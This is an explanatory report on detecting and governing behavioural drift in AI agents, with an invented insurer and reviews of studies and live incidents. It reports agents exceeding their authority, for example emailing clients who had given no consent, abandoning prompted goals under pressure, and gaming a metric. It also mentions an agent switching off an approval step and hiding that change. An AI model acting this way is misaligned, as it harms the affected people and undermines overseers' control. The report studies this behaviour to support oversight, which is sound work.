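# Governance thresholds for behavioural drift in AI agents

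## What behavioural drift is and when it concerns governance

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task, using tools such as a database, a payment system, an email account or another agent. An organisation normally tests an agent and approves it for a particular job before putting it to work. Behavioural drift is a lasting, unintended change from the behaviour the organisation approved. Governance thresholds are levels of drift, fixed in advance, at which the technical team can no longer handle the change alone and someone with authority over the agent must review it or act on it.

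An agent is harder to approve than ordinary software because it does not follow a fixed sequence of steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent's work on a task as a path in which the model chooses each step based on the results of earlier steps, so two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ. An organisation therefore approves a pattern of behaviour, such as how often the agent asks for help, how often it makes errors and which records it consults before acting. The organisation records this approved pattern as the baseline and compares later behaviour with it.

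In an invented example, an insurer uses an agent for small claims. The agent handles 500 claims each working day, with an average payment of €400. It refers 6% of claims to staff and wrongly pays 1%. Staff can examine 80 files a day. A random audit sample takes up 25 of those, leaving room for 55 others, mostly referrals.

| Invented insurer | Working day | Week | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handled | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
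| Claims referred to staff (6%) | 30 | 150 | 600 |
| Claims wrongly paid (1%) | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Money wrongly paid | €2,000 | €10,000 | €40,000 |
| Files staff can examine | 80 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Random audit files among them | 25 | 125 | 500 |

The money row assumes that wrong payments are of average size and counts the whole payment as lost.

### What counts as drift

Suppose the invented insurer's agent pays the same hail claim twice one morning. That is a failure, and staff can reverse the payment and look for the cause. It is evidence of drift only if double payments keep happening at a rate that the approval tests did not show. Drift can also occur without an identifiable failure. A Mondaq legal commentary from March 2026 describes a hypothetical scheduling agent that begins to decline certain types of meeting because doing so improves its metric. The agent still completes its tasks,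 and the figures look normal. The commentary argues that monitoring for anomalies in single actions will probably miss this change because it lies in the pattern of actions.

Language models also vary from one run to the next. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the spread of answers to an identical prompt, and reserves "behavioural drift" for progressive change over time. Only progressive change fits the definition above. The invented agent could refer 27 claims on Monday and 34 on Tuesday without having drifted. With 500 claims a day and a referral rate of 6%, chance alone typically moves the daily count by about five either way. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, similarly distinguish temporary performance fluctuations from silent updates by a supplier, which can permanently alter a model's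 behaviour.

An approved change is not drift either. If the insurer decides that its agent should refer 10% of claims and records the decision, the baseline moves. Kaptein and colleagues propose a mechanical way to separate approved changes from others. The organisation registers each agent with a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition, and checks the running definition against that code at the start of every task. A new prompt or tool produces a different code, so an approved edit requires a new registration. This check would not catch a change in behaviour that leaves the definition as it was. An approved edit can also have side effects that its approver never intended, and these are drift if they last, because nobody decided on them.

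The terms data drift and concept drift are used for older predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants. Data drift means that the inputs change over time, and concept drift means that the relationship between inputs and desired outputs changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) takes this distinction from the machine-learning literature. For the invented insurer, a stormy autumn with many more roof claims would be data drift, and a court ruling that obliges insurers to pay for a kind of water damage they used to refuse would be concept drift. Both are changes in the world around the agent, and its behaviour may or may not change with them. According to *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), agents may cope with some of these shifts better than older systems, which need retraining. If the agent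 goes on refusing claims for that kind of water damage after the ruling, its behaviour has not drifted, but its decisions are now wrong. An insurer that watched only for changes in behaviour would miss this, but it could catch the problem by also counting decisions that are wrong under current law.

Statistical tests developed for predictive models have another weakness when used on agents. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that standard drift detection focuses on outputs, and that an agent can produce much the same outputs through a different process. If the hypothetical agent stopped checking for earlier claims on the same damage, its payments might look unchanged for months, until people discovered they could claim twice.

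Terminology in this field is still unsettled. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, defines "agent drift" in general as a progressive degradation and reserves "behavioral drift" for cases where agents take up strategies they did not show at first. Defining drift as degradation is a problem for governance because it assumes the change is bad. Some drift is harmless or even an improvement, and most of the work in governing drift is distinguishing these cases from the rest. A 2026 article from ISACA, the professional association for IT audit, uses "intent drift" for a separate problem, in which a security control outlives the threat an organisation built it to address.

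### Where drift comes from

Many agents run on a language model hosted by an outside supplier. As Chishti and colleagues explain, the supplier can change the model's weights, its safety policies or the servers behind it while the address and version name stay the same, so the organisation using the model gets no request to approve the change. Release notes help little because they describe general improvements and do not cover one customer's rules on formatting, error handling or domain logic.

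A second source of drift is the organisation's own changes to the prompt, the standing written instructions that the model receives with every task. Someone in the invented insurer's claims department might add a line asking the agent to be considerate towards people who have suffered a loss, and the agent might then start to treat doubtful claims more leniently. For this reason, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends auditing prompt edits to check that each has a matching approval and change record.

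Added tools and data can have the same effect. The same paper describes a legal agent that cites superseded authorities after a faulty data pipeline adds outdated cases to its case law database, even though nobody has changed the model or the prompt. A vendor's update to a connected tool may also change what the tool's outputs mean.

Drift caused by memory occurs only in systems that keep notes on past work, and ordinary use is enough to cause it. Mint's October 2026 opinion piece *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate* gives the example of somebody who mentions once that they prefer a low-cost option. The agent stores this preference and later treats it almost as a standing instruction, in decisions that cost should not determine. The experiments in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) produced a similar effect in every model tested.

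Finally, the environment may change. Repair shops that deal with the invented insurer may learn which wording gets an invoice paid without questions and begin to use it. The agent then handles claims the same way as before, although the claims it receives have changed.

Most of these sources can alter behaviour without any visible change to the host application's code, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* notes of model versions, prompts and retrieved data. An organisation's existing change control usually begins when a programmer submits new code, so these changes may not trigger a review.

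### How tolerable changes add up

Rath describes a router agent that assigns work to three specialised agents. Over hundreds of interactions, it comes to favour some of them, its queries shift towards common but unsuitable phrasings, and the handovers gain unnecessary steps. Each change is minor and often imperceptible in an isolated evaluation, but together they noticeably degrade the system. The router is an illustration and Rath's figures come from simulation, although Kaptein and colleagues cite the paper as having demonstrated the effect. The reasoning that small changes can add up does not depend on those figures.

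Suppose the invented insurer could measure the share of wrongly paid claims exactly. Each month, it compares the share with the previous month's and accepts any rise below 0.2 percentage points. The share rises by 0.15 points a month, each time adding 15 wrong payments and €6,000 to the monthly total, so the agent passes every review. After six months, the agent wrongly pays 1.9% of claims, or 190 a month, compared with the approved 1%, or 100 a month. The excess over those six months totals 315 claims and €126,000. If the insurer had compared each month with the approved 1%, the rise would have exceeded its limit in the second month.

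Checks on single actions can miss drift in the same way. Kaptein and colleagues' scheme scores every proposed step for the probability that it violates a policy, and they concede that it may not detect drift if each step scores below the level at which the software intervenes.

### Risk exposure, compliance profile and stakeholder impact

Drift can do damage in more than one way, and a measure of one kind of damage may say little about another. Risk exposure is how much harm or loss the agent could cause, given how often it acts, how often it errs and what an error costs. For wrong payments at the invented insurer, that is

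10,000 claims a month × 1% × €400 = €40,000 a month.

The compliance profile covers the laws and internal rules that apply to the agent and how well it complies with them. Stakeholder impact covers the agent's effects on customers, staff and others, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

Financial exposure, compliance and the treatment of customers can each worsen while the others look stable. Suppose an insurer's claims agent still wrongly pays 100 claims a month, but its errors shift to larger claims and the average rises from €400 to €800. Exposure doubles to €80,000, but the error rate stays the same and customers seldom complain about receiving money they were not owed. Or the agent might keep paying the right sums but break the insurer's own rules by no longer recording its reason for each refusal. Compliance gets worse, though no money is lost and no customer notices. Or it might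 start asking people who file by post for extra documents, so that they wait three weeks while others wait three days. If no rule sets a deadline, both the accounts and the compliance reports will look fine.

TechTarget's *Why AI forces security-first governance* describes a similar, hypothetical case in which a system for prioritising customer enquiries breaches no policy and its metrics stay largely intact, but some groups of customers wait longer and complain more. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, notes that a recommendation model's accuracy can hold steady while user satisfaction falls or a protected group fares worse. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, sorts monitoring into six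 categories, including functionality, compliance and large-scale impacts. These categories do not match the three terms above one for one, and the report calls the field's common terminology "nascent". Still, a single overall score for an agent would let an improvement in one respect offset a deterioration in another.

### Risk appetite, indicators, limits and alarm levels

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The invented insurer accepts some wrong payments because having a person read every file would make honest customers wait and cost more than it saved. This appetite is an attitude, so nobody can check an agent against it until a limit makes it definite. The limit is the true level of risk, non-compliance or harm beyond which the organisation is unwilling to go on as before. Kaptein and colleagues express the idea mathematically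 as a "risk budget" for a whole fleet of agents.

Auditors check a random sample of 500 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims, so the insurer can only estimate the true share that its agent wrongly pays. The number of wrong payments the auditors find is an indicator, a quantity that the organisation measures regularly as a sign of changing risk. At an error rate of 1%, they should find five wrong payments in an average month, but finding two or eight would be unremarkable. Some indicators are also late, such as complaints that arrive weeks after the decisions that caused them.

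The organisation therefore needs an alarm level as well as a limit. An alarm level is the measured reading at which someone must investigate or act. It will usually differ from the limit, because the reading is noisy and delay carries risk. Detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm it sets off, during which the agent keeps working. "Threshold" covers both limits and alarm levels.

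### When a change concerns governance

With a baseline and an indicator, an organisation can detect that its agent's behaviour has changed, but the monitoring literature offers much less on whether the change matters. Of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 18 address how to distinguish and measure drift, and only three address how to link technical measurements to effects on users or the organisation. Naveed and colleagues caution that detectable drift does not by itself demonstrate a loss of performance. Whether a change is material depends on the workflow in which people use the system's output. Chishti and colleagues write that "detection alone is not governance". The organisation must still decide which changes are relevant to its application, how much deviation it will tolerate and what should happen when a change exceeds that limit.

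Kaptein and colleagues also leave this gap open. They write that monitoring for drift requires a baseline and a criterion for "when drift has become governance-relevant", but they list the criterion among their open problems. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. It comes partly from Kyvvu, a company that builds software for governing agents, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the omission.

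A change in behaviour can be treated as a governance concern if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether it pushes risk exposure, non-compliance or harm to stakeholders past a limit. The second is whether it exceeds oversight capacity, meaning how many cases overseers can examine properly and how fast they can detect, decide and intervene. If the hypothetical agent begins to write shorter letters that customers understand as well as before, the change meets neither test and the technical team can record it.

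The tests can give different results. Suppose the share of wrongly paid claims rises to 3% while referrals stay at 30 a day. Staff could still read 25 more files a day, so nothing in their workload would reveal a problem, but the insurer is losing €120,000 a month, which would exceed any limit set below that sum. Suppose instead that the agent becomes more cautious and refers 12% of claims, with no more wrong payments than before. It sends 60 files a day to staff, who also have 25 audit files to read and can manage 80 in all. The queue grows by five files a day, or 100 a month. Losses are still well below any limit. But staff who want to clear the queue may well read each file faster or put off the audit sample, which the insurer needs to find out whether wrong payments have passed their limit.

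## What has been observed about drift in AI agents

Most evidence about drift in AI agents comes from experiments in which real language models do invented jobs. A smaller part comes from live services, mainly a coding agent and some chatbots whose behaviour changed while people were using them. A third source is a simulation by Rath, whose figures later papers cite. How Rath ran the simulation matters because some proposals for governing agents take their timescales from it.

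### The 847 workflows in *Agent Drift*

Rath reports on 847 workflows in which several agents pass work to one another: 412 in enterprise automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. Rath uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline, then computes an "Agent Stability Index" over a rolling window of 50 interactions. The index combines 12 measures, such as the similarity of answers, the order of tool calls and how often a human has to step in. A value of 1 means perfect stability. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Stable systems completed 87.3% of tasks, and drifted ones completed 50.6%.

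Rath describes these workflows as simulated, with synthetic labels for right and wrong answers and agents modelled on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. The abstract says only that drift "could" lead to such losses. Someone who read only the limitations section could easily take the paper for a field study, because that section says the data "derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and gives observation windows of up to 18 months. The methods section makes clear that those months are simulated too.

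This may explain why Kaptein and colleagues treat the degradation as demonstrated. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) correctly write that Rath "simulates 847 workflows", but under the heading "Anchoring to observed data". They use the median of 73 interactions to support their claim that agents without adaptive controls break a constraint within hundreds of operations. The invented insurer's agent handles 500 claims a day. If the median held for that agent and each claim counted as one interaction, drift would typically begin on the first morning.

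The figures are weak even as simulation results. Rath sorts systems into stable and drifted using an index that already includes human interventions and disagreements between agents, so it is unsurprising that drifted systems needed about three times as many interventions. The onset figure also depends on the measuring rule. A window of 50 interactions cannot fill before the fiftieth, so a median of 73 is not far above the earliest possible reading. Rath also counts onset from an index below 0.85, while the paper's own detection rule requires three consecutive windows below 0.75. The paper offers a hypothesis about how drift might accelerate and a list of things worth measuring, but its numbers are not a sound basis for an organisation's threshold.

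### Goal drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four real models for goal drift, an agent's departure from the objective in its prompt. They put each model in charge of a simulated stock portfolio and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. They then sent it news and emails that argued for the other goal but never ordered a change. Their score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. They ran each test with 20 random variations.

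When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding an explicit instruction to pursue only that goal nearly eliminated the drift, but the instruction was less effective when the agent had to follow a temporary goal before returning to its main one. In that test, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, more by failing to sell the old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

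Arike and colleagues altered the agent's history to look for the cause of drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most drift scores fell well below the originals. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. Agents seem to imitate patterns in their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the team calls this evidence only suggestive.

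In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps of direct pressure. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which an older, weaker model, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did not drift. In a harder version, with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

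The inherited record in the pressure test came from a single run of GPT-4o mini. The effect was much weaker in a second setting, an emergency room where the agent had to rank waiting patients. This setting also shows that a drift score is a poor measure of harm. The agent was assigned to put insured patients first and was pressured to put the sickest first, so an agent that drifted would have treated patients better by most people's standards.

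Replacing a drifting model may not reset an agent's behaviour. If the invented insurer replaced its model but kept the notes on past claims, the new model might adopt the old behaviour, and a test on fresh claims without those notes would not reveal it. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tested claims handling. The experiments measure change within one long run, and an agent that starts every task with an empty history would lose the drift when the task ended. Only agents with memory, very long sessions or handovers could carry it further.

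Drift can build up quickly in coding agents. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming requests in a row, with ten runs per setting. In one setting, the prompt told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while comments in the code urged it to check again for security. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in almost no runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth request, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 hardly changed. A compliance check on the first request would have passed all three models and missed GPT-5 mini's later drift.

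### A small firm's agent with and without written limits

The pressure in these studies is rather artificial. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested something closer to ordinary office work. He simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, 415 synthetic contact records and a part-time compliance consultant. The agent had to email quarterly results to current clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. Only 14 people met all three conditions. A simulated manager then sent six messages complaining that the number was too low, without ever giving permission to relax the conditions.

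One version of the prompt included a sentence stating the three conditions, while the other mentioned only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. When given the same six messages, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the written conditions and in 13 of 15 without them. The abstract compares 2 of 15 with 13 of 15, but the lower figure comes from runs with three messages, and the difference is still large when both versions get six. In the worst run, the agent contacted 220 people, of whom 131 (60%) had given no demonstrable consent. The abstract gives this share as 94%, which is roughly the proportion who failed at least one of the three conditions.

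The emails were accurate and well written, so a compliance officer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong. But even with the written conditions, the agent searched for a wider group than it was allowed to contact in all 15 runs, including the 11 in which it then emailed nobody ineligible. An organisation would therefore have seen far more of the problem by counting improper searches as well as improper emails.

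Voroshilov tried four controls: repeating the agent's purpose at every turn, making the search tool refuse queries outside the conditions, checking each email before it went out, and keeping a log. With all four, the agent contacted nobody ineligible in 15 runs and reached all 14 eligible clients in 13 of them. Without the search restriction, the agent widened its search in 11 runs but did not act on the results. With only the log and the email check, it tried to send between 2 and 12 improper emails per run, and the check stopped them all. Those runs took about twice as many steps as runs with all four controls, and in two of them the agent reached nobody.

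Voroshilov concludes that each of the four controls is sufficient on its own, but his results support this only for the check before sending. He reports no runs with the search restriction alone, he says the log doesn't change behaviour, and 4 of 15 runs still went wrong when the prompt stated the purpose once.

Voroshilov's larger claim is that deployment practice matters more than model capability. He argues that one missing sentence changed the outcome while the model, the records and the pressure stayed the same, so a small firm that concentrates on choosing the safest model is focusing on the wrong thing. The experiment shows that the sentence mattered a great deal for one model, deepseek-chat. It can't show whether the sentence matters more than capability, because capability hardly varied. The only other model was GPT-4o, in two runs that both used the vague prompt and hit a length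 limit. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), an experiment with agents that respond to challenges in public forums, did compare models and found separate effects from the model version, the provider and the policy in the prompt. Voroshilov also declares a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance.

The 13 bad runs may not count as drift. An agent that never received the conditions has no written behaviour to depart from. Voroshilov also lists no runs with the vague prompt and no pressure, so the agent might have emailed too many people even without pressure. The experiment is better evidence that approved behaviour should be written down than it is of how often agents depart from it.

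A side result is more relevant to change over time, because the agent dropped a different rule when it was given different records. With one set, ignoring the investor condition would have raised the pool from 14 people to 94, and the agent dropped that condition but kept the consent rule. With another set, ignoring the investor condition would have raised the pool only from 8 to 19, and the agent dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs. A firm's agent could therefore start breaking a different rule when only the customer database has changed.

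### Changes in live services

The best-documented field case of 2026 is Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Three separate changes made it worse that spring, although the underlying models had not changed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on 4 March to cut waiting times, and reversed this on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Anthropic said that a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 16 April the company added an instruction to be less wordy, which harmed the quality of the code, and withdrew it four days later.

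Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not easily tell them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and neither internal use nor the company's tests initially reproduced it. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different builds from customers and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality. Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she found largely match the company's account, though that account does not confirm everything in her analysis. Her audit is the closest example in this evidence of an outsider checking a live agent against its earlier behaviour, and it was possible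 only because the session files still existed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September of that year.

Other observations of live services concern models or chatbots without an agent's tools. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots the same questions twice a day. Mistral's answers changed mid-month, at the same time as its chat interface, and did not change back. Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out. Claude Sonnet 5 gave different answers on exactly the days when it reported a different training cutoff date.

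An agent's behaviour may change even when its developer requests a fixed model version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes eight runs in May and eight in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o. A score for how strongly the model's evaluations shaped an agent's preferences averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper reports checking that the protocol and version were identical, and attributes the change to a silent update. That is plausible, but a fault in the test software could also produce exact zeros in every run. Chishti and colleagues also suspect a silent change, because a database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. A single failure in a small manual test could just as well be ordinary variation.

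None of this evidence comes from following an organisation's own agent through many months of the job it was approved for. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study systematically whether nominally fixed versions stay stable. Tools for detecting drift also lack field trials. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for agents in production, but it was tested on synthetic data, and its only users so far are its own developers and one small private deployment. Kaptein and colleagues say that records of agents' work, with reliable judgements of what counts as a violation, do not yet exist at the scale they need. Published cases probably also underrepresent changes that users have little reason to complain about. The Claude Code changes became public after many users had complained, but a change that made a claims agent slightly too generous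 would produce few complaints.

### Sudden steps, slow slopes and changes in one group of cases

Most of the live cases look like step changes, in which behaviour shifts within a day or so, usually because someone altered the model or the software around it. Some of these changes reverse before anyone has understood them. Five days can be long enough for a change to count as lasting, since the hypothetical insurer's agent would handle 2,500 claims in that time.

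Writing about drift often describes it as gradual, but the evidence for gradual drift comes from Rath's simulation and from experiments within a single run. Averaging can also make abrupt changes look gradual. In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, each run either broke the instruction at a given request or did not, so averaging ten runs that each switched abruptly at different points would produce the same smooth rise. The three separate changes to Claude Code looked like a general decline for much the same reason. Slow drift may still be common in deployed agents, because few people have kept the records that would reveal it.

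Some changes affect only one group of cases. The Claude Code bug affected only sessions that users had left idle. Chishti and colleagues found that code for login checks stayed stable across model versions while tasks involving structured data did not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a fixed model version and found that one component of its bias halved while a closely related one stayed the same, a change that a single summary score could have hidden.

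*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents can exceed their authority repeatedly on the same tasks. It ran each task four times. Among tasks where agents exceeded their authority at least once, they did so in about 83–86% of runs. If violations occurred at random in, say, 30% of all runs, the figure would be only 39%. The paper does not measure change over time, but it suggests that an organisation should look for the kinds of case that go wrong repeatedly.

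The shape of the drift matters for thresholds because very different changes can produce almost the same monthly total. In the table, the fictional insurer's agent starts at its approved error rate of 1%, and auditors check their usual 500 files a month.

| Invented change | Wrong payments in the month | Errors auditors would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 |
| Step: 3% of all claims wrongly paid for one week, then back to 1% | 150 | 7.5 |
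| Slope: a rise of 0.15 percentage points a month, in its third month | 145 | 7.25 |
| One group: 6% of roof claims wrongly paid, where these are a tenth of all claims | 150 | 7.5 |

Seven or eight errors would not be unusual even for an agent that had not changed. Counting errors by week would help reveal a sudden rise, comparing them with the approved rate instead of last month's would help reveal a gradual one, and counting roof claims separately would help reveal one confined to that group. But counting by week or by claim type leaves fewer files in each count. The random sample would contain only about 50 roof claims a month, in which auditors would expect to find three errors a month instead of the usual one every two months.

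## Recording the approved behaviour that later behaviour is compared with

An agent's baseline describes the agent, including its prompt and tools, and records measurements of how it behaved when the organisation approved it. Staff can use the description to check whether anyone has altered the agent, and the measurements to check whether its behaviour has changed even if the description has not.

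### What to record at approval

Kaptein and colleagues give each agent a record of its purpose, risk class, owner and tools. Their scheme rejects an agent before it starts work if the record lacks a purpose, risk class or owner. The record also needs the exact model version. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a proposal for describing the software that connects a model to its tools, requires a model version for each role, because an agent may use one model for its main work and another for subtasks.

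A list of components does not show what the agent may do with them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that existing inventories of software and models leave this out, and proposes a separate record of the agent's authority. For example, if the invented insurer's payment system sets the limit on each payment, raising that limit from €1,000 to €50,000 would not change the agent's model, prompt or tools.

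The agent should not be able to edit the record of its own approved behaviour. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* warns that if a system generates its description from its own settings, an agent that can switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of the description.

The measurements should be recorded as ranges, since an unchanged agent's results still vary from run to run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running an agent repeatedly on the same task while keeping the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed. The spread of results shows how much variation is normal for that class of task. For the invented insurer, suppose the agent refers 15% of roof claims and 5% of all others, which gives the approved 6% overall.

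| Part of the baseline | Invented insurer's entry | How to check it later |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide small claims and refer doubtful ones | Compare with the work it now receives |
| Owner | Head of claims | Confirm that this person still has authority over the agent |
| Model | Supplier and exact dated version | Hash for the name, test prompts for the model behind it |
| Prompt, tools and permissions | Full text and settings | Hash |
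| Memory | Copy of the agent's notes at approval | Compare with its current notes |
| Roof claims referred | 3 to 12 of 50 a day | Daily count |
| Other claims referred | 14 to 31 of 450 a day | Daily count |
| Wrong payments found by auditors | 1 to 9 of 500 files a month | Monthly audit |

These ranges would cover about 95% of days or months if the counts varied only by chance. Real counts may vary more, because one storm can produce many similar claims. The insurer should therefore check the ranges against actual runs.

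Separate ranges prevent a false alarm when the mix of claims changes. In a stormy autumn, roof claims might rise from 10% to 30% of the total. The hypothetical agent would then refer about 40 claims a day instead of 30, even if it treated each type of claim as before. The overall count would look like drift, but the referral rates for roof claims and for other claims would not have changed.

### What a hash reveals and what it misses

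A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. The hypothetical insurer could put the agent's definition (its prompt, tool list, permissions and model name) in one file, store the file's hash at approval, and compare it with the hash of the file in use. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, whether a corrected spelling mistake or a new payment tool. Staff would have to compare the two versions of the file to see what.

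In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj treat every prompt edit as a change to the model. If the prompt no longer matches the approved version, the agent is suspended until someone has reviewed the edit. They recommend checking the riskiest agents at every run, the middle tier daily and the lowest tier weekly. With a daily check, the invented agent could decide 500 claims under an unapproved prompt. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, so it makes more sense to check before every task, as Kaptein and colleagues propose.

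The hash covers the model's name but not the model itself, which the supplier can change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 model addresses at ten suppliers and recording the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next words or word fragments. It flagged a change when the average probabilities shifted far more from one 24-hour period to the next than was usual for that address.

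In just over four months, the team flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses, across seven of the ten suppliers. All but three affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none affected the 19 addresses at OpenAI. The team could not confirm what had happened. Two suppliers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. Two others did not reply. At least one flagged change was probably superficial.

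This test costs about $0.14 a year per address at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, but only 23% of the addresses they could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities the test needs. Other methods need only the model's text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that a slight change to the model alters how often each answer appears. Those prompts are specific to one model and may stop working after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending a fixed set of prompts to every model, before and after any change.

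These probes would show the invented insurer that its model had probably changed, but not whether the model now decided claims differently. To check that, the insurer could keep a fixed set of old claims with known correct decisions and rerun them after each alert. Neither the probes nor the old claims would reveal a change in the environment, such as repair shops adapting their invoices to the agent, so the insurer would also need to audit current claims.

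### Testing the baseline itself

A baseline taken from a few easy cases, or from an agent that was already making mistakes, would make later comparisons misleading. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore set four tests for the baseline. To build it, software converts the agent's written reasoning from each approved run into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and averages the lists. Later reasoning counts as drifting when its average is farther from the baseline than a threshold, which they calibrate by resampling the approved runs.

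| Test | Requirement | Defect it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The test prompts span the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases and hostile inputs | The baseline omits some of the work |
| Internal consistency | The spread of the reasoning stays below a ceiling set for the risk tier | The average blends different ways of working and describes none of them |
| Sample size | At least 500 runs for the highest risk tier, 200 for the middle and 50 for the lowest | Chance has too much influence on the average |
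| Human review | People mark at least 10% of the runs as acceptable reasoning | The agent reasons consistently but badly |

The first two tests conflict, because covering more kinds of work also increases the spread. An agent with several quite different tasks will probably need a separate baseline for each.

The risk tier depends on a score calculated as 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools. Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools score adds up points for each tool, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for actions that cannot be undone, with a maximum total of 20. The middle tier starts at 15.2 and the highest at 28.5. The invented agent would score 4 for autonomy because staff mainly see the exceptions. It would score 8 for tools if it can read files (0.5), draft letters (2.5) and make payments (5). Any impact score from 6 to 10 would then put it in the middle tier,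 so it would need 200 runs, and people would review at least 20 of them.

Two hundred runs may be enough to estimate an agent's average style of reasoning, but they are too few to establish its error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the insurer would expect two wrong payments in 200 runs, and about one time in eight it would find none. An agent with twice that error rate would make two or fewer wrong payments nearly a quarter of the time. Someone who read only 20 runs would find no wrong payments about four times in five. The insurer would need a much larger sample for its error baseline, such as the 1,500 files its auditors check in a quarter, where it would expect about 15 errors.

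The reasoning baseline has other weaknesses. Narayanan and Nagaraj concede that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and they tested their method only on synthetic data, without running a language model. The four tests are still useful for other baselines, because a set of measured error rates can also omit part of the work or come from too few cases.

### When a supplier releases a new model

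A new model may phrase its reasoning differently even when its decisions are just as good, which would make comparison with the old average meaningless. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require the organisation to suspend the agent as soon as the model version changes, discard the old baseline, and repeat the approval tests before letting the agent work again. They allow no exceptions in the two higher risk tiers. Whether the law also treats the updated agent as a new system is a separate question.

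For the invented insurer, suspending the agent would be far more disruptive than reviewing 20 runs. Suppose the tests take three working days and 1,500 claims arrive in that time. If staff could decide 80 claims a day instead of examining files, they would settle 240 and leave 1,260 waiting. The agent might clear that queue quickly once restarted, but many customers would have waited days for a decision that normally takes minutes.

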